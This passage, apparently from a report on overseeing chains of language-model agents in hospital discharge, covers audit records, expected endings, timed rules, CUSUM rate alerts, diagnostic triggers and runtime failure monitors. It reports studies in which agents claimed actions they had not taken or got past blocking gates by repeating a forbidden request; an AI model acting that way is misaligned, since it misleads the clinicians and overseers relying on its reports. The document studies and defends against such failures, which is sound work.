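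The amended AI Act helps a little by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. The agreement is meant to help the provider comply, so it gives the hospital no right to see a supplier's logs.

Until the law goes further, the hospital has to secure its access to vendors' records by contract. Each contract should set the same retention period, based on how late harm can appear, and a deadline for handing over records on request. It should also require the vendor to provide copies before it closes or the contract ends. At each handoff, the sender and receiver can both sign a hash of what passed between them and send it to the hospital. If the companies running D1 and D2 later produce different versions of the summary, the hospital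 can compute the hash of each version and see which one matches the hash they both signed.

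## Terminal states and outcomes: when an ending is unexpected

Even a complete and unaltered record of the discharge would show a case that closed normally at 11:31. Its terminal state, "discharged, follow-up booked", is what the designers intended, yet the patient bled on day 9. To notice such cases, the hospital has to state what it expects to happen both in the workflow and to the patient.

The workflow's terminal state has only a few possible values, and the software can read it as soon as D5 finishes. The patient's outcome may take weeks to appear and someone has to look for it, so the hospital must decide beforehand what to look for and for how long. An *adverse outcome* is one involving harm of a kind and severity the hospital has defined in advance. For the blood thinner, this might be any bleed that needs hospital treatment within 30 days of discharge. A bruise would not count, and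 neither would a bleed on day 31. The cut-off is arbitrary, but without one, staff could decide after each case whether it counted.

### Permitted endings, forbidden endings and no ending

A list for the discharge workflow could start like this:

| Kind | State of the case | How the software recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Discharged, follow-up booked | D4 and D5 have records, and the clinic has the appointment |
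| Permitted | Discharge postponed | A doctor has accepted the case back |
| Permitted | Dose referred | A pharmacist has accepted the case |
| Forbidden | Discharged without an approved dose | D4 has a record but D3 does not |
| Forbidden | Discharged with a false booking | D5 reports an appointment that the clinic does not have |
| No ending | Stalled | The case is still waiting in an agent's or a person's queue |
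| No ending | Dropped | A step is still due, but the case is in nobody's queue |

A check that runs when a case closes never runs on a stalled or dropped case. The hospital can find these cases by searching every night for chains that have been open for more than, say, 24 hours.

Ordinary software also drops cases. *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes a health record system that sent orders for care to a queue clinicians did not know existed. One order was for a psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled the appointment, and he later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and was hospitalized.

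MeriTalk reported that the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders between October 2020 and June 2021 and did not alert the people who had placed them. Reviewers looked for harm from the lost orders in 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events, two of them major. According to VA OIG, the VA's health service rated the problem "very difficult to detect". Nextgov's *Issues with VA’s new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) notes that the department has since addressed it.

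### "Every agent finished in a permitted state"

Someone defending the discharge might argue as follows:

1. Every agent finished in a permitted state.
2. If every agent finishes in a permitted state, the chain ends in a permitted state.
3. A chain that ends in a permitted state is safe.
4. Therefore the chain was safe.

Premise 1 is true because D1's task was to deliver a summary, and it did. Premise 2 is true for this chain but not in general. At the VA, for example, a clinician could finish placing an order and it could still disappear on its way to the next step.

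Premise 3 is false. A patient can reach the state "Discharged, follow-up booked" on either the right or the wrong dose. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 summaries omitted a result that should have changed the dose. If all 1,000 cases end in this state, the chance that a case which reached it has such an omission is still 2%. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently and carry on to an unsafe result.

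The hospital could strengthen premise 3 by including more about the patient in the state, for example "discharged, dose checked against the latest kidney result". Like any fixed rule, this would help only with dangers the hospital had already listed.

### A planned manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

Premise 3 also failed in a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, though this case involved one vehicle's software, not a team of language-model agents. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet.

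Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Cruise, Exponent concluded that the software had classified the collision as a side impact and therefore had the taxi pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 units of the driving software and states that a taxi with the updated version would have remained stationary.

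*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by Exponent and one by a law firm. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, stopped 1.78 seconds later, then set off again after 0.05 seconds and reached 7.7 mph. The software eventually stopped the manoeuvre because a wheel was slipping, without recognising that a person was trapped. Had it not stopped, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

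Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that is not necessarily the least risky option. Pulling over was appropriate for the collision the software had recorded, just as the ordinary dose was appropriate for the patient as described in D1's summary. If "pulled over and stationary" had been on a list of expected endings, the result would have passed the check with the pedestrian still under the car. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move again. The hospital equivalent is to require a person's approval before an agent takes its standard next step after an unusual event.

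### Four ways to say what was expected

A fixed list of permitted endings is the simplest way to state an expectation. It is quick to write and easy to check, but it does not cover the steps leading to the ending. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating tests of agents, includes checks on the steps because the final state cannot show whether an agent followed the right procedure. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, grades the result and the process separately.

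*Timed rules* set a deadline between two events. An example is the rule that someone must acknowledge every abnormal test result within 24 hours. In metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the rule for a result *r* is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{abnormal}(r)\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,24]}\,\text{acknowledged}(r)\big)$$

**G** means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and **F** with its interval means "at some moment between 0 and 24 hours later". The formula means that whenever result *r* comes back abnormal during the case, someone acknowledges *r* within 24 hours.

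Without the deadline, monitoring software could never reach a verdict. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the rule that a grant must eventually follow every request. An unanswered request may still get its grant, and a new request may go unanswered after any grant. With a deadline, the software can report a violation as soon as the time runs out. It still cannot confirm that everyone has kept the rule while new results may arrive, as some do after the patient has gone home.

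Suppose the kidney result arrived at 07:00 on the day of discharge. The software would report a violation at 07:00 the next day, almost 20 hours after D4 closed the stay but eight days before the bleed. But if an agent opening the chart counted as acknowledgement, D1 would have satisfied the rule without mentioning the result to anyone, and the software would report no violation.

An ordering rule that stops D4 from closing a stay while an abnormal result is unacknowledged could prevent the discharge. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested gates that enforce such rules on seven language models that had to follow set procedures with simple arithmetic tools. Blocking a forbidden step with a warning improved compliance in five of the seven, although a model could still take the step by repeating the request. A stricter gate, which ended the run after repeated violations, gave the worst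 results of the three settings for four models because they had no chance to recover. In a hospital, a forced stop would prevent the forbidden ending but leave the case stalled, so someone has to be responsible for picking it up.

*Conformance checking* compares the whole recorded path with a model of the process. *Impact of Threshold Setting for Event Log Repair on Conformance Checking* describes a method that replays the log and the model side by side. A step that occurs in both is a synchronous move, a step missing from the log is a model-only move, and an extra step in the log is a log-only move. Against the workflow as designed, D1 to D5 produce five synchronous moves and a perfect score. If the model also required a direct look-up of the kidney result before D2, there would also be one model-only move.

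In medicine, a departure from the model may be good care, as when a doctor rightly gives a frail patient less than the protocol dose. In *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement*, Hoang, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies on putting care guidelines into computable form, 14 of which measured adherence. Three gave more weight to some kinds of deviation than to others, but few considered the patient's other illnesses or the clinician's reasons. Software could find the deviations, but whether they were clinically warranted remained largely unresolved.

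The last approach is to *predict the risk for each case* and treat an outcome as unexpected if it was improbable for that patient. Harry and Samara (2026), in *Conformance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring for Early Detection of Sepsis Deterioration*, used records of sepsis patients from a Dutch hospital. Their models received only the first 3, 5 or 10 events of a case, with laboratory values, timings and measures of how far care had departed from the usual path. The best model scored 0.744, which means it gave a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 74% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

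A predicted risk can also hide an error. Suppose the discharged patient had a 4% chance of a serious bleed on the right dose and a 12% chance on the dose that D2 set. A model that uses the actual dose returns 12%, so the mistake that may have caused the bleed also makes it look less surprising. The hospital should compare outcomes with the risk under correct care, which is 4% in this case. How improbable an outcome must be to trigger an alert depends on how many false alarms staff can handle.

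### Agents with no single correct route

D1 to D5 always run in the same order. If one agent planned each discharge instead, it might start by checking one patient's kidneys, but start with a call to another patient's daughter because nobody at home can help with the medicines. Both plans may be sound, but comparing them with one standard path would mark at least one as a deviation.

CHAI's *Agentic AI* framework notes that agents which plan their steps as they go often have no single canonical workflow. If developers can specify the whole workflow in advance, the use case is narrower and easier to monitor. When they can't, CHAI suggests auditing the steps of a proposed plan against expert review or a set of acceptable plans. Mirto and colleagues similarly want validation to describe acceptable variation rather than require exact repetition.

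An expert who reads the plan before the agent acts could notice that it lacks a step for checking recent test results. But the agent may not follow an approved plan, so the hospital must also compare the plan with the recorded steps. A plan that looks sound can still fail in its content, as "summarise the chart, then set the dose" did for D1 and D2.

Any set of acceptable plans will also have gaps. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined a widely used test of customer-service agents and found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer. In some of these tasks, one check accepted the alternative while another penalised it. Rules about timing and order help because they apply to every route. For example, an agent should not close a stay while an abnormal result is unacknowledged, whatever plan it followed.

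### Hard cases

The terminal state is permitted in all four of these cases:

| Case | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| The discharge chain | Adverse | Faulty |
| A death in palliative care | Expected | Sound |
| A correct refusal | Discharge a day late | Sound |
| The mistyped weight | Good | Faulty |

Suppose a patient goes home under palliative care, which aims at comfort when a cure is no longer possible, and dies two weeks later. If the hospital counts every death within 30 days as adverse, it will investigate this one, and the family may have to answer questions about a death that went as everyone had hoped. A better approach is to compare the death with the plan that the patient and doctors agreed on before discharge. A death at home from the known illness, with pain under control, matches that plan. The definition of an unexpected death also has to cover its cause and manner, because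 a death from a tenfold overdose of morphine departs from the plan even though the patient was expected to die.

In an example of a correct refusal, D3 notices that the summary has no kidney result, declines to approve the dose and sends the case to a doctor. The patient goes home a day later. A dashboard that counts completed discharges would show a failure, and if the hospital tuned its agents to raise that count, it would teach D3 to approve more doses. The refusal was right given what D3 knew, even if the patient's kidneys turn out to be healthy. The refusal is a permitted ending only once the doctor has accepted the case.

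The mistyped weight from the earlier variation led to a lower dose that happened to suit the patient's kidneys. Cao and colleagues counted comparable cases, which they call "corrupt successes", in simulated airline and retail service. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of the runs that the test scored as successful involved at least one violation, such as misstating a policy or claiming an action that the agent had not taken. The count treats a small misstatement and a forbidden refund alike. A language model judged the runs, but the researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. A few successes were accidents in which the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act.

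### Joining later outcomes to a closed chain

To learn about the bleed, the hospital has to keep watching after D5 has finished. It could do this in five steps:

1. When a chain closes, the software starts a watch period of, say, 30 days and notes which outcomes to look for.
2. Every night, it searches new admissions, emergency visits and reports of deaths for patients whose watch period is still running.
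3. If it finds a match, it adds the event, date and source to the closed chain. The earlier records and the terminal state stay as they were.
4. A clinician confirms whether the event meets the definition of an adverse outcome.
5. If the period ends without a match, the software records "no harm found".

The software matches a readmission to the earlier discharge by patient identifier, since the readmission has its own chain identifier. If the patient had two discharges in the past 30 days, the software should attach the readmission to both chains and let a reviewer assess the cause.

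An outcome record can miss harm. Suppose that 30 of a hospital's 1,000 patients bleed within 30 days, and six of them go to other hospitals. The first hospital records 24 bleeds and files the other six cases as uneventful. Those six may later serve as examples of chains that went well.

The gap can also distort comparisons. Suppose the hospital uses one version of the intake agent in the city and another at a rural site. Each version handles 1,000 discharges, and 30 patients bleed in each group. If 90% of the city patients who bleed return to the same hospital but only 50% of the rural ones do, the hospital counts 27 bleeds in the city group and 15 in the rural group. The rural version then looks almost twice as safe, even though the two are equally safe.

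Deaths at home are even easier to miss, because a patient who has died is never readmitted. Research data have similar gaps. The Dutch log includes returns to the hospital's emergency room, but Harry and Samara did not have consistent data on deaths, so they defined deterioration as admission to intensive care or one type of discharge associated with severe illness.

Insurers' claims, regional record exchanges and death registers can fill some of these gaps, though the data may arrive late and the hospital needs a legal basis to use them. A phone call in the second week would reach many patients sooner. Patients who attend the appointment that D5 booked can also say whether anything went wrong. The hospital should therefore distinguish patients known to have been harmed, patients known to be well and patients whose outcome is unknown. Anyone who misses the six-week appointment belongs in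 the last group until someone has reached them.

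## Alerts: catching bad endings without too many false alarms

Attaching the bleed to the closed chain achieves little until someone acts on it. A hospital needs two kinds of alert.

A *single-chain alert* concerns one case. Software might send one at 11:31, as the discharge closes, so a pharmacist can phone the patient before any harm occurs. It might also send one on day 9, so the doctors treating the bleed know that an agent set the dose.

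A *rate alert* is based on many cases. Suppose a vendor updates the intake agent, and serious harm after discharge then rises from 2 to 4 cases per 1,000. Any one case could be bad luck, and only the higher rate suggests a fault. The hospital can go back to the old version while people investigate.

### Twenty harmful chains in ten thousand

Suppose a group of hospitals runs 10,000 discharge chains a month, and 20 of them end in an adverse outcome. Software scores every chain as it closes, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful chains, but also 5% of the other 9,980, which is 499 false alerts. The share of alerts that are real, called the *positive predictive value*, is

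$$\frac{18}{18+499}\approx 3.5\%$$

Raising the sensitivity hardly helps, since catching all 20 bad endings would only lift the share of alerts that are real to 3.9%. Raising the specificity to 99.5% helps much more, because false alerts fall to about 50 and 26.5% of alerts are real.

The same software would look excellent in a test where half the chains ended in harm, because about 95% of its alerts would be real. *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers* (2026) shows this effect with six machine-learning models and records of 124,053 emergency visits. The models' positive predictive values ranged from 82% to 100% on balanced test sets, but from 0% to 16% on imbalanced ones. A hospital buying an alert should ask for its positive predictive value at the hospital's own rate of harm.

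### What electronic triggers find

Hospitals have long used a simpler kind of single-chain alert. An *electronic trigger* is a rule that searches health records for a pattern that often follows a mistake, such as an unplanned return soon after the patient went home. Clinicians then read the flagged records and judge whether anyone missed a chance to make the right diagnosis. Studies of these triggers concern decisions by doctors and nurses, but the bleed on day 9 is the same kind of signal as an unplanned return.

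Singh, Giardina and colleagues, in *Electronic health record-based surveillance of diagnostic errors in primary care*, applied two triggers to 212,165 visits at two US health systems. They limited the search to 14 days because returns after three or four weeks were less clearly linked to the first visit. The reviewers did not know which records the triggers had flagged.

*Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* (Mahajan, White and colleagues, 2025) examines five children's emergency departments. *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* (Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents narrower rules for US veterans' hospitals, each pairing particular symptoms with a later event.

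| Study | Pattern in the records | Records reviewed | Missed diagnoses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Unplanned admission within 14 days | 674 | 141 | 20.9% |
| Singh and colleagues | Other unscheduled visit within 14 days | 669 | 36 | 5.4% |
| Singh and colleagues | Neither (comparison group) | 614 | 13 | 2.1% |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Return and admission within 10 days | 1,996 | 60 | 3.0% |
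| Mahajan and colleagues | Move to intensive care within 24 hours | 829 | 16 | 1.9% |
| Zimolzak and colleagues | Dizziness, then a stroke or mini-stroke within 30 days | 82 | 39 | 48% |
| Zimolzak and colleagues | Abdominal pain and abnormal temperature, then admission within 10 days | 104 | 31 | 30% |

The narrow rules probably do better because a stroke soon after a visit for dizziness suggests one particular missed diagnosis, whereas a return to hospital can have almost any cause. For the discharge chain, "a bleed within 30 days of going home on a blood thinner" would be a better trigger than "any readmission". But each narrow rule covers only one danger, so the hospital needs many of them.

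Zimolzak and colleagues also trained models to sort the flagged records, which raised the two shares to 92% and 93%. These figures are probably too high because they combine the training and test records.

A quick initial screen can greatly reduce the number of records that need detailed review. In the children's departments, reviewers dismissed 2,786 of 2,937 flagged records at this stage. They assessed the remaining 151 with the Revised Safer Dx Instrument, a 13-item questionnaire, and found missed diagnoses in 76. Just over half of these errors had harmed the child. The count excludes any errors in the dismissed records.

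The comparison group shows that visits without an alert can still involve errors. Most visits lead to no quick return, so even an error rate of 2.1% among them could add up to more missed diagnoses than the triggers find. *Identifying diagnostic errors in the emergency department using trigger-based strategies* (Mahajan, Bellolio and colleagues, 2025) found errors in only 5.4% of flagged returns at another emergency department, and in none of 34 unflagged records there. But if the true rate among unflagged visits were 2.1%, a sample of 34 would contain no errors about half the time.

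### Language models as second readers

Most flagged records contain no error, so several hospitals have tried having a language model read them first. Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, tested six models on 288 emergency cases that physicians had also judged. Among 191 patients who returned and were admitted within 72 hours, the physicians found 21 missed diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 93 of the 191 cases, including 18 of the 21 missed diagnoses. Missed diagnoses made up 19% of the cases the model flagged, compared with 11% of all 191.

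The models did worse on 97 patients who moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours. Physicians found 18 missed diagnoses, and the models caught between 1 and 10 of them. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that works on one trigger will work on another.

GPT-5 mini agreed most with the individual physicians but found the fewest errors in both groups. Physicians found no error in 249 of the 288 cases, so a model that nearly always answers "no" will agree with them in most cases. A hospital should therefore judge a screening model by the errors it finds rather than by how often it agrees with physicians.

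Marks and colleagues estimate that screening could cut physicians' reading time from 24 hours to 12.2 while catching at least 80% of the errors. They chose the cut-off scores using the same cases, so a hospital should expect to save less time on new ones. Newer models than the ones they tested may do better.

*Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a narrower task, looking for infections after surgery. GPT-4o mini caught every infection and reduced manual screening by 66%, but it wrongly flagged about three in ten uninfected patients.

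*Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis using sequential eTriggers* tested a trigger that combined fixed rules with a language model. Physicians' checks suggested that 45% of its alerts were real. Staff also rated the usefulness of the model's case summaries, which scored 4.1 out of 5 for giving feedback to individual clinicians but only 1.4 for improving the system. The low score is a concern for decision chains, where the useful finding is often about a handoff. A summary of the invented case might correctly report that D2 set too high a dose without mentioning that D2 never received the kidney result.

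### A chart for a changing rate

For rate alerts, hospitals can borrow the *CUSUM chart* (short for "cumulative sum") from factory quality control. It keeps a running score that rises with each harmful chain and falls slightly with every other one. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation*, give the formula for detecting a rise from a normal rate $p_0$ to an unacceptable rate $p_1$:

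$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+W_t)$$

$$W_t=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if chain } t \text{ ended in harm}\\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

The score $S$ starts at 0 and can't fall below it, so a long good period can't offset a later bad one. When the score is set to detect a rise in the rate of harmful chains from 0.2% to 0.4%, each harmful chain adds 0.693 and each other chain subtracts about 0.002. After one harmful chain raises the score from 0, about 345 other chains bring it back. If the hospital sets the alert threshold at 4, six harmful chains in quick succession would cross it.

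Once the rate has doubled, the average gain per chain is

$$0.004\times 0.693-0.996\times 0.002006\approx 0.00077$$

Dividing 4 by this gives roughly 5,200 chains. The hospital group with 10,000 chains a month would get its alert in about two weeks, but a hospital with 300 a month would wait about 17 months. By then, about 21 of its patients would have come to harm, 10 more than at the old rate.

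This estimate ignores the floor at zero. A fuller calculation gives a somewhat shorter average wait, and it also gives the average gap between false signals when nothing has changed:

| Threshold | Average wait after the rate doubles | Average gap between false signals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 chains | 10,000 chains |
| 4 | 4,200 chains | 105,000 chains |

At 10,000 chains a month, a threshold of 2 would cause a false signal about once a month, and a threshold of 4 about once every ten months.

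*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) tried the chart on a year of births at a hospital in Bristol. It counted babies in poor condition five minutes after birth, normally 0.60% of first-time mothers' babies and 0.29% of other mothers'. The chart signalled twice in each group, and there were 27 such babies over the year, ten more than expected.

Some of the four signals may have been false. With the low threshold Sibanda and Sibanda chose, chance alone would cause a signal every 1,730 births to first-time mothers, and the hospital had 1,966 such births that year. They accepted this because a higher threshold could have missed a return to the hospital's earlier, worse rate. A signal is a reason to check the data first and then look for a cause.

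A rate can also rise because patients are sicker. Cordier and colleagues adjust for this by giving each patient an expected risk $p_i$. To detect a doubling of the odds of harm, the two steps become

$$\ln\frac{2}{1+p_i}\ \text{ after harm},\qquad \ln\frac{1}{1+p_i}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

For a patient with a 4% risk, harm adds 0.654 to the score and an uneventful ending subtracts 0.039. That subtraction is about 20 times as large as for a patient with a 0.2% risk, so a month with many frail patients no longer raises the score by itself.

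The adjustment depends on how well the risk model predicts outcomes. Sibanda and Sibanda built a model that explained less than 1% of the variation, so they discarded it and charted the two groups of mothers separately. Splitting the groups leaves fewer cases on each chart, which slows detection.

Small hospitals need to pool their data. If 34 hospitals with 300 chains a month use the same version of the intake agent, a shared chart would cover about 10,000 chains a month and could reveal a faulty update in weeks. Each hospital should still keep its own chart, because a problem at one site would barely move the shared score.

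### Outcomes that arrive late

The hospital can call a chain harmless only after the 30-day watch period, but the two-week estimate assumes that it knows each outcome at once. If staff entered bleeds immediately and uneventful cases a month later, the score would count the bleeds first and climb even if the bleed rate had not changed. The hospital should therefore enter every chain at day 30. This lengthens the delay from two weeks to more than six. In that time, about 15,000 chains would close and the doubled rate would harm about 30 extra patients.

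An earlier sign of trouble, called a *proxy*, can shorten the wait. Software could compare each summary from D1 with the laboratory system and count omitted results that should have changed the dose. In the earlier example, the rate of such omissions was 2%. If it rose to 4%, the threshold of 4 would be reached after roughly 500 chains, which takes less than two months even at 300 chains a month. There is also no 30-day wait for an outcome.

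Diagnostic safety work has long used proxies, and *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that certain electronic triggers can help detect diagnostic delays early. But a proxy can improve while patients do no better. For example, D1 might start including every kidney result while D2 ignores them. The hospital therefore needs both charts, the proxy chart for speed and the outcome chart to confirm that the proxy still tracks patient outcomes.

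### Catching a failure during the run

The earliest warnings come while the agents are still working. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested such warnings on 2,823 agent runs. One monitor learns from successful runs what each step usually looks like, including the text, the tools used and the time taken. It then adds up a new run's deviations from that pattern in a CUSUM (cumulative sum) score. This takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step, far less than a second language model would need to judge each step.

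Simple fixed checks did better. One recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every required tool call. On the same runs, the two approaches compared as follows:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

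Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so he collected 120 new ones and left the checks unchanged. They caught 93% of the failures, again without a false alarm on 64 sound runs.

With no false alarms in 127 runs, the true rate could still be about 2.3%, or about 230 false alerts in 10,000 chains. The evidence is stronger for a third check, which tests whether a tool's reply has a form the tool can produce. It raised no alarms in 1,825 sound runs and caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the information given to the agent.

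When Dubey moved the learned monitor from one company's language model to another's without retraining, it raised false alarms on 75% of sound runs and ranked failures no better than chance. Retraining restored most of its accuracy. This matters to anyone who buys agents from a vendor. If the vendor replaced the model behind D2, for example, the monitor could suddenly start raising many false alarms.

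It also needs time to gather evidence. At its usual setting, it caught only 4.8% of failures in an outside collection of agent runs, and 61% of those failures were over within three steps. The discharge chain has only four decisions after D1's error.

Calling in a language model as a judge only when the monitor flags a possible failure could combine the monitor's speed with the model's understanding. In a simulation that assumed the judge would catch 90% of failures, Dubey found that this arrangement kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would give. With a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught only 55% of failures, the 82% fell to 43%. Using both the monitor and the judge makes sense because they miss different failures. The monitor caught every run with corrupted information, while the judge recognised only 18% of them but caught every run in which the agent had drifted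 from its goal.

A warning during the run also leaves time for repair. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed. This rescued 45% of them, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. Also giving the agent the correct figures did not improve the result.

These tasks used simple tools and had answers that software could recalculate. A monitor with no outside source to check against will miss any number that is plausible but wrong. In the discharge chain, the learned monitor would probably miss D1's omission, but the earlier fixed rule, which looks up the latest kidney result, would catch it.

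### When a warning changes the outcome

A good alert can distort the data that the hospital uses to judge it. In the example of 10,000 chains and 517 alerts at discharge, suppose pharmacists follow up every alert and prevent harm to 12 of the 18 flagged patients who would otherwise have been harmed. The hospital then records only eight harmful chains, six with an alert and two without.

| Measure | If nobody acts | If staff prevent 12 cases |
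|---|---|---|
| Harmful chains recorded | 20 | 8 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 18 of 20 (90%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 18 of 517 (3.5%) | 6 of 517 (1.2%) |

The software is as accurate as before, but it looks less accurate because staff used it well. If the vendor retrained it on these records, it would learn that 12 dangerous discharges were safe.

The hospital can avoid this by recording what staff did after each alert and having a pharmacist judge whether the original dose was wrong, whatever happened to the patient. It can also run new alerts silently at first, as Marks and colleagues recommend for language-model screening, and compare the scores with outcomes that no alert has affected. But withholding a warning is hard to defend when the software finds a clear danger, so the hospital should act on obvious errors even during the silent trial.

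Rate alerts also miss errors that people correct before they cause harm. If D1 starts to omit twice as many kidney results and pharmacists correct all the additional wrong doses, the rate of bleeds stays flat while the pharmacists' work grows. A second CUSUM chart that counts corrections would reveal the change.

A proposed measure called P(harm) faces this problem too. *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) defines it as the estimated probability that a case involving AI has an adverse outcome of at least a set severity within a set time. An independent reviewer must have examined the case. Each estimate covers one workflow and one version of a model, and it must allow for how ill the patients were and for local conditions.

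Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients bleed within 30 days of a discharge handled by version 3.2 of the intake agent. The unadjusted P(harm) is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1% to 4.3%. A newer version with 20 bleeds in 1,000 patients might be safer, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 3% also includes patients who would have bled anyway. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker warn that P(harm) does not measure the share of harm caused by AI unless the hospital has a valid comparison. The hospital could get one by introducing the agents ward by ward in random order and comparing the wards that have them with those still waiting. The proposal is useful mainly because it requires a hospital to set the severity, time limit and method before it sees the results. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker call the evidence behind it early and mixed, and they present the dangers they list, such as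 clinicians' overreliance on AI, as hypotheses to monitor.

### Alerts that people keep reading

The physicians in the study by Marks and colleagues took a median of five minutes per case. At that speed, 517 alerts a month would take 43 hours to review, or about 2.4 hours for each real alert. At a specificity of 99.5%, review would take under six hours a month, or about 19 minutes for each real alert.

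The larger problem is that staff may stop paying attention to the alerts. A pharmacist who dismissed all 517 unread would be right 96.5% of the time, and doing so could easily become a habit within a few weeks. Hospitals already see this *alert fatigue* with drug warnings that prescribers click past. Because of it, a less sensitive alert can be the better choice. If staff open only a third of the 517 alerts, they will see about six of the 18 real ones. An alert with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5% would produce about 64, and staff who read them all would see 14 real ones.

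Hospitals can protect attention by sorting alerts into tiers, so that only the clearest and most urgent interrupt anyone. Every alert also needs an *owner*, a role that someone fills on every shift, with the authority to act. For the discharge workflow, the tiers might be:

| Alert | Owner | Deadline | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose conflicts with the latest kidney result | Duty pharmacist | Before the patient leaves | Stop the discharge |
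| A patient returns with a bleed within 30 days | Medication safety officer | Same day | Preserve the records and open a review |
| The CUSUM score passes 2 | Manager of the discharge agents | Next weekly meeting | Check the data and recent updates |
| The CUSUM score passes 4 | Chief medical officer | Same day | Suspend the agent version |

An alert without an owner can go unanswered, like the veterans' orders that went to a queue nobody knew about. If the owner does not respond by the deadline, the software should pass the alert to a named deputy.

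The hospital should also track how many alerts of each type turn out to be real and how long owners take to open them. If owners take longer and longer to open one type, its rule probably needs tightening, or it belongs in a lower tier.

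## Finding the decision that made the difference

After the alert on day 9, the hospital can retrieve all five decisions behind the discharge, but it still has to work out which one to fix. *Failure attribution* means identifying which agent and which step caused a chain to fail. Researchers usually look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the chain succeed.

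Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, put this definition into symbols. Let $\Omega$ be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let $R(\tau,t)$ be the run $\tau$ after someone has replaced step $t$ with a correct one, left the steps before it alone and let everything after it run again. For a failed run, the decisive error is at step

$$t^*=\min\{t:\Omega(R(\tau,t))=1\}$$

In the discharge chain, a correction at any of the five steps might have protected the patient:

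| Decision | Correction | Likely effect | Did the agent have reason to do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Include the kidney result | D2 sets a lower dose | Yes, the result was in the chart |
| D2 | Set a lower dose | The patient gets the right dose | No, the summary gave no reason to |
| D3 | Refuse to approve without a kidney result | A doctor looks it up | Yes, if its job included noticing gaps |
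| D4 | Keep the stay open until someone checks the kidneys | The same | No, it saw only an approval |
| D5 | Book a blood test for day 3 | Staff may find the problem before the bleed | No, it saw only a routine discharge |

The rule selects D1 because it comes first. Even there, "would have prevented the bleed" is too strong. In the earlier example, the patient had a 12% chance of a serious bleed on the dose D2 set and a 4% chance on the right dose. If the right dose never causes a bleed that the wrong one would have avoided, the chance that correcting D1 would have spared a patient who did bleed is

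$$\frac{0.12-0.04}{0.12}=\frac{2}{3}$$

One in three such patients would have bled anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. The hospital could instead define the failure as "the hospital sent out a dose that didn't account for the kidney result", which it can check. That definition rules out D5 as a candidate, because a blood test on day 3 comes too late to prevent that failure.

### Why "earliest" is a convention

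Choosing the earliest step guarantees a single answer whenever some correction would have worked, and repairing an early step spares every later agent a bad input. But other rules are just as workable, and they can select different decisions:

| Rule | Decision selected in the discharge chain |
|---|---|
| Earliest correction that would have been enough | D1 |
| Latest correction that would have been enough | D5, if a test on day 3 would have revealed the problem |
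| Latest decision where asking the same agent again would change the ending | D1, or none |
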